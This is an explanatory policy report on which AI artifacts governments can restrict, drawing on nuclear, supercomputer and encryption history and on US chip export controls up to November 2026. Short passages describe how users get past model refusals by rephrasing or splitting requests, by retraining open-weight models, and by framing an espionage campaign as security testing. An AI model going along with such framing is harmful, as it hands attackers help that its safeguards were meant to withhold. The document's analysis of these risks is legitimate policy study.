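# Which AI artifacts can be restricted: chips, model weights, algorithms, training data and hazardous knowledge

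## What can be restricted in AI, and what restriction is for

Governments and AI developers try to keep dangerous AI capabilities out of some people's hands by restricting artifacts, the things that AI development uses or produces. An artifact can be a chip, a dataset, a training method, a trained model, or a single answer from a model. The United States, for instance, requires licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the leading American laboratories generally do not let outsiders download their best models. Some artifacts are much easier to move across borders than others. Servers full of chips have to be shipped, but a researcher can memorise a training method.

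### From chips to answers

Training an AI model requires a training method, data and a large number of chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes these technical inputs as algorithms, data and computing power, and adds the skilled people who put them together.

The chips are mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs, which perform huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Pre-training, the first stage of training, uses tens or even hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Very few factories can make the most advanced of these chips, and those factories depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that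 print the circuits.

For a language model, the data consist largely of text and code from the internet. Developers clean this material before they use it. They take out duplicates, and they can also take out passages that contain dangerous knowledge. Later stages of training use smaller and more valuable material, including reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. Other models learn from DNA or protein sequences and then predict or design biological molecules; these are biological design models, and Evo 2 is one example. They can matter at a much smaller scale than language models. When the Biden administration ordered developers in October 2023 to report large training runs, it set the threshold at 10^26 calculations for models in general and at 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models that learn mainly from biological sequences. (The Trump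 administration has since revoked that order.)

The training method determines how much capability a developer gets from chips and data. An algorithmic insight is an idea about how to build or train models that gives more capability for the same computing power. The best-known example is the transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading models. Sastry and colleagues pointed out that its inventors worked with about as much data and computing power as other researchers already had. The advance came from their idea, which they published.

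Training is a long series of small corrections. The model makes a prediction, such as the next word of a text. The training software measures the error and adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the network to make the next prediction slightly better. After billions or trillions of examples, the developer has a very long list of numbers that record these strengths, called the weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The model card *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion weights for a model that Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, released in July 2026. Moonshot stores each weight in about four bits, so the model takes up roughly 1.4 terabytes and fits on one ordinary hard drive.

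Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the requirement at 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train a frontier model and a single cluster of a few GPUs to run one copy. A company with millions of users needs many more because it runs many copies at once, and most of the world's AI computing already went into running models by 2024 (Sastry et al., 2024). But someone with a narrow and harmful purpose may need only one copy. A government that controls large clusters can therefore influence who trains a frontier model, but it has very little influence over who runs a model that somebody else has trained.

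Developers offer their models to the public in two ways. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the developer's servers and users send questions to it. The developer can watch how people use the model, change its safeguards or switch it off. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and gives up all of these controls. Nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards with modest effort.

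Hosting a model protects its weights, but a developer can still copy part of its capability by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report* describes cases in which researchers made highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. They started from models that already had a good deal of general ability, so 1,000 examples would not be enough to build a frontier model from scratch. Distillation helps developers who are behind catch up, but it cannot by itself take them past the model they are copying.

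A model's answers can also be dangerous. Elicited hazardous knowledge is information that a user gets by questioning a model and that is useful for causing mass harm. Much of it may already be in libraries, so researchers try to measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a dangerous task with a model than with the other resources they have. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

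Sastry and colleagues mainly distinguish chips from data, algorithms and trained models. Chips are physical, and if one person has a chip another person does not, whereas the other three are easy to share and hence hard to control. The distinction is sound, but it puts very different things in the second group. A company can guard closed weights, which are a single large file, but a training method may fit in a paragraph, and a competitor may discover it independently.

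### What restriction can mean

Secrecy is the oldest form of restriction, and it often suits AI companies commercially. Laboratories guard their weights because the weights are what they sell. They also publish fewer of their training methods than they once did, which *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) attributes to commercial interest. The same paper suggests that protecting algorithmic secrets gets less attention than protecting weights. Data can also be kept secret, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) includes high-quality reinforcement-learning environments among the things that an international agreement might keep from spreading.

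Export licensing lets a government decide case by case who abroad may obtain a technology. The United States has applied it to advanced chips bound for China since October 2022 and has since tried applying it to model weights and to access to hosted models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes these steps. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May, before its main obligations took effect. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its hosted models Mythos and Fable.

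Chip licensing has also widened. A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may still rent one in another country, and in November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule against this in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Because the government fears that buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand will pass such chips on, suppliers also need a licence to send them there, unless the buyer is American-owned.

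A ban on publication has to come early to have any effect. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, stressed that developers lose control of model weights once they are released. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that U.S. Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models. That power might conflict with the constitutional protection of speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considered it unclear whether weights are speech, but argued that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections regardless. The speech problem looks worse for restrictions on training methods, since a scientific paper plainly is speech.

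Vetted access means that a developer or data owner checks who people are and gives only some of them access. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls this structured access and recommends it for potentially dangerous models. Vetted access works for hosted models and for datasets that a custodian controls. Two weeks after the June 2026 order, the American government resorted to vetted access when it exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos.

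The mildest restriction leaves a model available to everyone but withholds certain answers. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that scan questions and replies. Ordinary users hardly notice these safeguards, but determined ones can sometimes get around them by rephrasing a request or breaking it into harmless-looking pieces. They can also retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing, which is why *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* proposes research into models that resist such retraining or run only on particular hardware.

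### Whom a restriction is aimed at

Whether any of these measures works depends on whom it is meant to stop. A rival state has money, intelligence services and laboratories of its own. If the United States cuts China off from American hosted models, Chinese users can turn to Chinese ones, which in mid-2026 were markedly weaker at cyberattacks but still usable. In July of that year, British and American government testers ran models against a simulated corporate network that took 32 steps to break into completely. Woodward and Rogoyski noted that the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, against six or seven times for the strongest closed models.

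States can also get past safeguards that would stop a less skilled user. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's hosted coding agent in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. The group got around the model's refusals by presenting the work as defensive security testing, though it broke into only a small number of its targets.

By contrast, a small criminal or terrorist group could not build a giant cluster even if chips were on open sale, so chip controls hardly affect it. It also has no laboratory of its own, so it has to download an open-weight model or query a hosted one. Vetting and refusal affect such a group directly. They affect a lone individual with little training even more, because that person may not know how to disguise a request or tell a wrong answer from a right one.

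Firms are different again because courts can reach their assets and managers. A licence requirement can stop a law-abiding chip manufacturer or cloud company, and governments mostly restrict states by placing duties on the firms that supply them. Those firms then have to know who their customers are. In June 2026, Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone.

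### Denial, delay and two kinds of target

A restriction can deny someone a capability indefinitely or only delay when they get it. If a laboratory keeps a new model on its own servers and comparable open-weight models appear a year later, everyone without access to the first model gets the capability a year late. Such a delay may be worth a lot if defenders use the time, for example to repair software or stockpile vaccines, but may be worth very little otherwise.

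In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner makes a second distinction, between frontier and fixed-capability targets. A frontier target is whatever is most advanced at the time. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability that the restriction is meant to keep from people permanently.

A limit on giant computing clusters targets frontier models, the most advanced at any given time. These models need the most chips, and the number has been growing, so a government that wants to limit how many players can train them can look for very large, conspicuous purchases. The limit can serve this purpose even though last year's models have become cheap. Toner thought export controls on chips were a fairly realistic way to limit the number of frontier developers, but useless for stopping someone with eight GPUs in a basement.

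Preventing AI from helping novices make a known pathogen is a fixed-capability target, because the pathogen does not become harder to make as AI advances. A model that is good enough to help a novice today will still be good enough in five years, when many more people will be able to train or run one like it. Toner compared this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

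The computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls each year, but the rate is uncertain. Barnett cited estimates ranging from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year. If a training run needs 100,000 GPUs today, at the low estimate it would need about 3,700 in three years, which would still fill a facility that inspectors could find. At the high estimate it would need less than one. It would be unwise to count on the high rate lasting three years, but even at the low rate, a project for the richest companies would be within reach of a mid-sized firm within a few years.

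The same measure can be used to hold back the frontier or to prevent a fixed capability, and the aim affects how it must be designed. Barnett described a regime in which states ban training runs above a set amount of computing power and gather all large groups of chips into monitored data centres. This could hold back the frontier for some time with a stable threshold. But Barnett wants to prevent any model above a certain level of danger, which is a fixed capability, so the threshold has to come down as methods improve. He expected that governments would also have to restrict research itself for the regime to last more than a few months.

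Frontier restrictions only delay rivals from gaining any particular ability, including the ability to build a specific weapon that a government fears. A successful restriction may keep rivals two years behind indefinitely, but in two years they will still be able to do everything the government's own laboratories can do today.

Governments faced similar problems with nuclear material, encryption and computers long before AI, and some of their restrictions held while others collapsed. Restrictions tended to hold under fairly specific conditions, such as a scarce physical ingredient or a small number of suppliers. Which of those conditions hold for chips, weights, hosted models, training methods, data and the answers that models give?

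## When past restrictions on technology and knowledge worked

American officials have tried to restrict technologies with military uses since the 1940s, and they have often asked outside experts which restrictions were worth having. A panel of the American academies of science, engineering and medicine considered university research in 1982, and a Stanford University group considered powerful computers in 1995. Each listed a few conditions for deciding whether a restriction was worthwhile.

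### Two earlier lists

The Corson panel (its chairman was Dale Corson) met at a time when some officials wanted tighter controls on what Soviet scientists could learn from American ones. In the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), it recommended leaving any area of university research completely open unless the technology met all four of these criteria:

1. It is developing fast, and little time passes between basic science and application.
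2. It has identifiable direct military applications, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
3. Its transfer would bring the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source of information about it, or the other possible sources are friendly nations that guard it equally well.

The panel expected very few projects to meet all four, and it proposed mild restrictions even for those. Universities could agree to keep citizens of certain countries out of a government-funded project, or to give the funding agency 60 days to ask for changes to a manuscript, but they would keep the right to publish. The panel thought that universities accounted for very little of the technology reaching the Soviet Union. It also doubted that controls could protect sensitive information for long, because the Soviet Union had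 many other ways to get it, some beyond American jurisdiction.

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, named three premises behind export controls on high-performance computers, the machines once called supercomputers:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security require these computers, and anyone without them can solve such problems only badly or not at all.
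2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military means to work on these problems.
3. The computers have features that make effective control possible.

If either of the first two premises is false, there is no reason to have the controls, and if the third is false, there is no way to enforce them. The third premise also assumes that countries of concern have no supplier outside the control system, which is close to the Corson panel's last criterion. Goodman and Wolcott used the same premises three years later, with Patrick Homer, in CISAC's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. (CISAC is Stanford's centre for research on international security.)

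### Eight conditions

Both lists deal mostly with whether a restriction is worthwhile. The Corson panel mentioned only rival sources as a factor in whether a restriction can hold, and the Stanford group's "features" could be almost anything. The eight conditions below are more specific. They are a new set, drawn from both lists and from the history of nuclear weapons, computers and encryption. A restriction can hold without meeting all of them.

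1. Physical bottleneck: the capability depends on a scarce material thing that governments can track. A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium.
2. Few holders: only a small number of people or firms have the thing or can supply it. In the 1980s a handful of American and Japanese companies made the world's supercomputers.
3. Recognisability: officials can tell the dangerous item apart from harmless ones. They lost this ability with computers in the 1990s.
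4. No other source: outsiders cannot soon make, buy or rediscover the thing for themselves. India built a supercomputer while it waited for an American one.
5. Skill barrier: the thing is of little use without know-how that is slow to acquire. Written instructions for handling plutonium do not make anyone a plutonium chemist.
6. Limited civilian demand: few legitimate users want the thing, so restricting it costs little. Encryption failed this test once banks and online shops needed it.
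7. Acceptance: those restricted go along with the rule, and the courts uphold it. American cryptographers accepted government review of their papers around 1980, but many fought the export rules of the 1990s.
8. Leak tolerance: one leak does not defeat the whole restriction. A smuggled computer serves one laboratory, whereas one copy of an encryption program can serve the whole world.

### Nuclear weapons

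The United States first tried to protect the atomic bomb by keeping information about it secret. During the Second World War it told most workers on the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, only what they needed for their own jobs, and it asked newspapers not to write about atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 banned exchanges with other nations on the industrial use of atomic energy and made weapons data secret from the moment anyone produced it, a doctrine known as "born secret". It also gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material. Some policymakers expected the American monopoly to last indefinitely, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

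Controls on materials worked better. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) recalled President Kennedy's warning that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Dozens of countries have since had the ability to build or acquire them, but only ten have done so, one of which, South Africa, later dismantled its arsenal. Efforts to stop the spread of these weapons came to focus on things inspectors can monitor, chiefly fissionable material, nuclear tests and missiles.

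Uranium suits this kind of control because natural uranium will not explode. A bomb-maker has to raise the share of one rare isotope from under one per cent to about 90 per cent, which takes a large industrial plant. Most power reactors need only a few per cent, so inspectors can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by taking a sample. Most governments also accepted inspection. Under the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, countries without them promised not to build any and got access to civilian nuclear technology in return. But the earlier American programme for sharing civilian technology, Atoms for Peace, probably sped up the spread of weapons, even as it helped create the inspection system.

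Nuclear secrets may have mattered less than the officials who guarded them assumed. The historian Alex Wellerstein, interviewed by D'Agostino (2021), argued that information on paper is rarely enough to build a bomb. He said he would probably die trying to follow instructions for turning one form of plutonium into another, because he had not studied chemistry since high school. Even the Soviet Union, which had a spy in the Manhattan Project, used his reports to check and coordinate its own work rather than simply copying a blueprint. Wellerstein thought that whether a country got the bomb usually depended on politics, cost, treaties, allies and sabotage rather than on access to written secrets.

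He made an exception for technologies in which the information is the finished product. The clearest case is a computer virus, because the code itself is the weapon.

Nuclear weapons met so many of the conditions at once that their history cannot show how much the physical bottleneck achieved alone. Many countries that could have built nuclear weapons had a powerful ally to protect them or decided they did not want a bomb.

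### Computers

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up a committee, CoCom, to coordinate their restrictions on sales to the Soviet bloc. Until the mid-1980s, American firms needed government approval to sell nearly any computer to a communist country. Goodman and colleagues called this policy "effective beyond reasonable expectations" and found few cases in which a hostile country had secretly obtained and used a Western high-performance machine. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, argued that the policy worked because the machines were large, manufacturers made few of them, and buyers depended on the manufacturer for long-term support. When Japanese firms began to compete in the early 1980s, Washington and Tokyo agreed to coordinate their controls, and for several years they did so just by keeping a list of the ten or so fastest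 computers.

Personal computers were much harder to control. They were small, factories in many countries made millions of them, and countless dealers sold them. In January 1985 the Commerce Department gave up restricting exports of the first wave of these machines, including models such as the IBM PC-XT.

The US government required a licence to export computers above a certain speed, which it came to measure in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces how the threshold rose from 195 MTOPS in 1992 to 1,500 in 1994 and, from 1996, depended on the destination. For a group of countries that included Russia, China, India and Pakistan, it was 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones. The government raised the limit for this group to 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in 2001 and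 190,000 in 2002.

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years because ordinary products kept catching up with it. The 2002 increase reportedly followed the launch of the Itanium chip, because a popular type of server with 32 of these chips ran at 190,000 MTOPS. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Eight years earlier, exporting many of them to a civilian buyer in China would have required a licence.

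Goodman and colleagues had proposed a method for choosing the threshold. They first estimated a lower bound, the speed below which control was unworkable. The bound depended on the machines' power, size and price, how many the manufacturers had sold and through which dealers, and how easily owners could upgrade them. They assumed that about two years after a model's launch, customers would start to replace it and the manufacturer would lose track of the old machines. In mid-1995 they put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

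They then looked for an upper bound, the speed at which important military uses began. One cluster of weapons research started at about 7,000 MTOPS and a cluster of military operations at about 10,000. In 1995 a useful threshold could still be set between the two bounds. But they forecast that uncontrollable computers would be fast enough for the weapons research within two years and for the military operations by 2000.

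The Clinton administration relied heavily on this study when it relaxed the rules in 1996, and the number of licences the Commerce Department issued fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. In *Export Controls* (1998), the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, objected that the Stanford group had offered no data or analysis to show that the computers were uncontrollable. The group had said that tracking becomes difficult once there are between 200 and several thousand machines, and it had called the costs of control intolerable without estimating them. Officials could not explain why they had set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS when the study classed everything below 4,000 as uncontrollable.

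GAO also found that American firms dominated the foreign market for these machines, and that their few competitors were in Japan, Germany and Britain, which had similar export controls. China's own best computers ran at about 2,500 MTOPS (China had announced one at 13,000, which American officials could not confirm). India's ran at about 2,000, and an American official said that Russia had never built one faster than that. GAO concluded that countries such as Russia and China could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without facing export restrictions.

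The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was an outdated Cold War concept that made little sense in a global market. Its Bureau of Export Administration had announced in May 1998 that computers above 2,000 MTOPS were widely available, as the Stanford group had predicted. Commerce counted the computers on the world market, many of them American, while GAO counted only what a buyer could get from sellers outside the control system. GAO's measure is the better test of the fourth condition, and by that measure the government gave up some control before it had to. But ordinary chips were getting faster so quickly that stricter rules would probably have gained only a few years.

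Faster chips also made dangerous computers harder to recognise. The export bureau, now called the Bureau of Industry and Security, published guidance in which the national security agencies found "no definitive line" between computing speeds that were useful to a military and those that were not. Engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a machine of only 958 MTOPS. Buyers could also link several permitted computers into one that exceeded the limit, although GAO found no evidence that countries of concern had illegally upgraded American machines. An Energy Department study found that personal computers were good enough to design a simple first nuclear weapon. Faster computers mainly helped countries such as China that already had data from nuclear tests, so controls on them could delay advanced weapons but could not stop a beginner from designing a crude one.

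Exporters also could not always recognise a dangerous customer. Silicon Graphics sold several computers to a Russian institute and later said it had understood they were for environmental science. Johnston noted that the institute was the nuclear weapons laboratory Chelyabinsk-70, and that a Commerce Department directory listed it as a weapons facility.

The Indian case shows how hard it is to judge a restriction, even afterwards. In 1990 the American manufacturer Cray applied for a licence to sell India a supercomputer. By the time the deal collapsed in 1993, India had developed its own machine, which it then sold in competition with Cray. One senator called this a total failure of the licensing process. Supporters of the controls replied that the delay had set back India's secret nuclear weapons work. Both may be right, since a restriction can delay a weapon and also create a competitor.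 India's Param computers ran on American microprocessors, so the United States had withheld a finished supercomputer while the most important parts for one were on sale.

By 1998 the Stanford group considered computer controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past", as CISAC summarised it.

### Encryption

Until the 1970s, hardly anyone except governments had a use for strong encryption. Then academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange coded messages without first agreeing on a secret key, and businesses began to send valuable information between computers. Officials at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared that strong codes would spread abroad. They tried and failed to get the National Science Foundation to stop funding the research. According to Vermeer, the agency then warned a society of electrical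 engineers that a conference on cryptography would violate arms export rules. The press reported that the agency was harassing scientists, and Congress held hearings.

The NSA did better when it talked to researchers openly. Discussions that began in 1979 led to a voluntary system in which researchers sent their papers to the NSA, which negotiated changes before publication. The Corson panel examined this system and thought it unlikely to work in most other fields, because the situation in cryptography was unique.

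The agreement lasted only while few people outside the field cared about encryption. In the late 1980s and 1990s, banks, hospitals and online shops came to need it, but the government still classified strong encryption as a munition. American companies could not sell it abroad unless they set aside a key that the authorities could use, and some lost customers to foreign rivals. Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program PGP had been on the internet since 1991. In 1996 a National Academies committee concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and within a few years the government dropped most of the controls.

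Vermeer thought the controls very likely limited the spread of strong encryption around the world. But determined users could still get it, and those users probably worried the intelligence agencies most. The controls also made everyone else less safe. To comply, engineers built deliberately weak "export-grade" options into technical standards, and researchers were still finding security holes in those options in 2015. In 2023 researchers found related flaws in a radio standard that police and other emergency services use.

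The courts' decision on the export rules was more limited than accounts of this period sometimes suggest. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the government told him he needed a licence. He sued and won in a lower court. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three appeal judges agreed with him that the rules amounted to a licensing system for publication. They also objected that officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, a limit the court called "little better than no constraint at all", as Internet Library reported. The judges held that programmers can use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express ideas. They did not extend this to all software, according to *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a summary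 by Columbia University's Global Freedom of Expression.

Less than five months later, the court's full bench voted to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, in an order also called *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999). The government relaxed its rules before the full bench decided, so Bernstein's victory on appeal never became binding precedent.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, got a more lasting decision. He wanted to post encryption code on the website for his course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley*, decided in 2000, a different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the judges did not strike down the export rules. They sent the case back to the lower court to consider the newly loosened rules, and they recognised that national security can outweigh protected speech.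 After Junger, a government could still restrict source code in that court's territory, but it would have had to show that the harm was real and that its rule would reduce it.

Controls on encryption could also survive almost no leaks, because nobody could have recovered every copy of a program such as PGP. When a computer went to the wrong buyer, the United States could sometimes get it returned or moved. A Chinese military institute obtained a Sun Microsystems machine without a licence in 1997, and it was back in the United States that November. After two years of negotiation, Russia moved 16 illegally obtained IBM computers from a nuclear weapons laboratory to a commercial centre in the same town.

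### Physical and nonphysical things

Vermeer compared nuclear technology and encryption with two further cases, the internet and genetic engineering. He rated all four on characteristics that affect how well governments and other bodies can govern them:

| Technology | Risks to security or safety | Both civilian and military uses | Hard for new developers to enter | Physical assets that can be controlled |
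|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less and less | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

(The "no" for military uses of genetic engineering reflects policy in the 1970s.)

Vermeer concluded that nonphysical assets are far harder to govern than physical ones. Nobody could take back a leaked nuclear secret, and a determined country could always discover it through its own research. He still considered secrecy necessary in many cases, but seldom sufficient. He also warned, based on the history of encryption, against policies that depend heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights.

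In his table, encryption is the only technology with neither high barriers to entry nor controllable physical assets, and it is also the one he calls a cautionary tale. This fits his conclusion, but four cases are too few to prove it. Encryption also had enormous commercial demand and raised a free-speech problem, either of which might have defeated the controls on its own. The internet is hardly a test of restriction, because the American government wanted it to spread.

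Genetic engineering shows that a restriction can work well when researchers accept it. In the 1970s, biologists worried that microbes with recombined DNA might cause cancer, and some of them called for a halt to certain experiments. University and industrial laboratories everywhere observed the halt until a 1975 conference produced safety rules. The community was small, the question was mainly technical, and the pause was temporary. Agreement was much weaker by 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genes. He had broken his country's regulations, and other researchers had known of his work without stopping him.

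### Secrets that nobody can count

Historical comparisons probably understate how well secrecy works. Historians can study secrets that leaked and restrictions that collapsed in public, but secrets that governments kept successfully are usually missing from the record. For example, British government mathematicians worked out public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, and the public did not learn of their work until 1997. The secrecy did not stop the technique from spreading, however, because academics came up with the same idea independently within a few years.

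The opposite bias can lead officials to credit their controls when a country never builds a bomb, even if that country never seriously tried. When D'Agostino asked whether American nuclear secrecy had failed, Wellerstein gave what he considered the most charitable case for it: secrecy might make a weapons programme slower and more expensive, and so give diplomacy a chance. He did not find this unreasonable, but said that evidence for it was hard to establish. Measuring the delay would require knowing how quickly the same country could have built a bomb if the information had been public.

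## AI chips: United States export controls since 2022

Advanced chips resemble enriched uranium more closely than any other AI artifact. They are physical and scarce, and a country that cannot buy them needs many years to learn to make them. The United States began restricting their sale to China in October 2022 and has loosened and tightened the rules several times since.

### How companies make an AI chip

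An AI chip combines a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed it data. A few companies dominate each part of the work:

1. Design. Nvidia, an American company with no chip factories of its own, designs most of the world's AI chips.
2. Lithography machines. These use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it.
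3. Fabrication. TSMC, in Taiwan, prints the logic dies for Nvidia and most of its rivals.
4. Memory. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of the world's HBM.
5. Packaging. TSMC also does most of the work of joining the dies to the memory, which takes thousands of tiny wires.

American rules reach the foreign companies on this list because their factories use American technology. China has its own companies for most of these steps, but they cannot buy ASML's best machines. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to use older machines and expose the same layer of a chip several times to get fine lines, which is slower, more expensive and riskier. The research organisation Epoch AI calculated that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's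 newest chips. It expected SMIC to stay about that far behind until 2030, since China is unlikely to have its own advanced lithography machines before then.

Huawei, which designs China's best AI chips, could make up for low transistor density with bigger dies, but bigger dies are more likely to contain defects. Huawei shrank the dies in its main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, probably so that SMIC would have to discard fewer of them.

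Software takes years to copy too. Developers have spent more than a decade improving CUDA, the software that runs on Nvidia's chips, and Huawei's equivalent is far less mature. When the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia's chips.

The Ascend 950 does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. (Analysts use the H100 as a unit, and count other chips in "H100-equivalents".)

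### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in 2019. Its rules of October 2022 were broader, requiring a licence to sell China any chip above certain technical limits, whoever the buyer was. Nvidia responded with slightly weaker chips that stayed within the limits, and in October 2023 the department tightened the limits. Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, to meet the new ones. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the department required a licence for them in April 2025. The US government lifted that restriction in July, but the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports.

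The United States extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the short-lived AI Diffusion Rule, which also covered model weights. It would have sorted all countries into tiers with different access to chips.

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee for the US government, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. Refusal had been the default for applications to export these chips to China, but officials would now consider each one individually. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips before they leave, according to the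 law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The softer policy applies only to chips shipped from the United States, and refusal remains the default for applications to send the same chips to China from anywhere else.

*When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), by the Washington think tank IFP, estimated that the January rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. But in July, Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) still called deliveries negligible. The first H200s reached the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reported that each company had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them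 outside mainland China.

By then Beijing seemed at least as reluctant as Washington. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security had been pressing his staff to approve sales faster. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November its interim chief executive said the company had stopped shipping them but did not explain why (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

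On 16 November 2026 the government moved sharply in the other direction. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, which means that it took effect, on 19 November, before the public could comment. It makes four main changes:

1. Rented computing. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies from Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China, or to their subsidiaries.
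2. Resale. Suppliers need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil too, but not for American-owned buyers if they report the sale.
3. Foreign factories. A factory that makes an advanced logic chip has to presume that it is a controlled AI chip. Designers from restricted countries now have fewer ways to show otherwise.
4. Repeal. The AI Diffusion Rule is formally gone.

(The bureau writes "super intelligence" wherever a reader would expect "artificial intelligence", because an executive order has changed the government's vocabulary.)

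Whether the first change applies depends on where the data centre's customer has its headquarters, not on where the data centre is. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) incorrectly described the change as a restriction on data centres in embargoed countries.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster explained that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that are linked and work as one. If a data centre starts renting more than this amount to Chinese companies after buying its chips, its owner will need a licence then. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get one. The bureau exempted commercial recommender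 systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, and threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter export rules on countries that tolerate evasion.

### How far behind China is

Since 2022, about 72 per cent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to an analysis of customs records in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Chinese share includes chips that China made itself.

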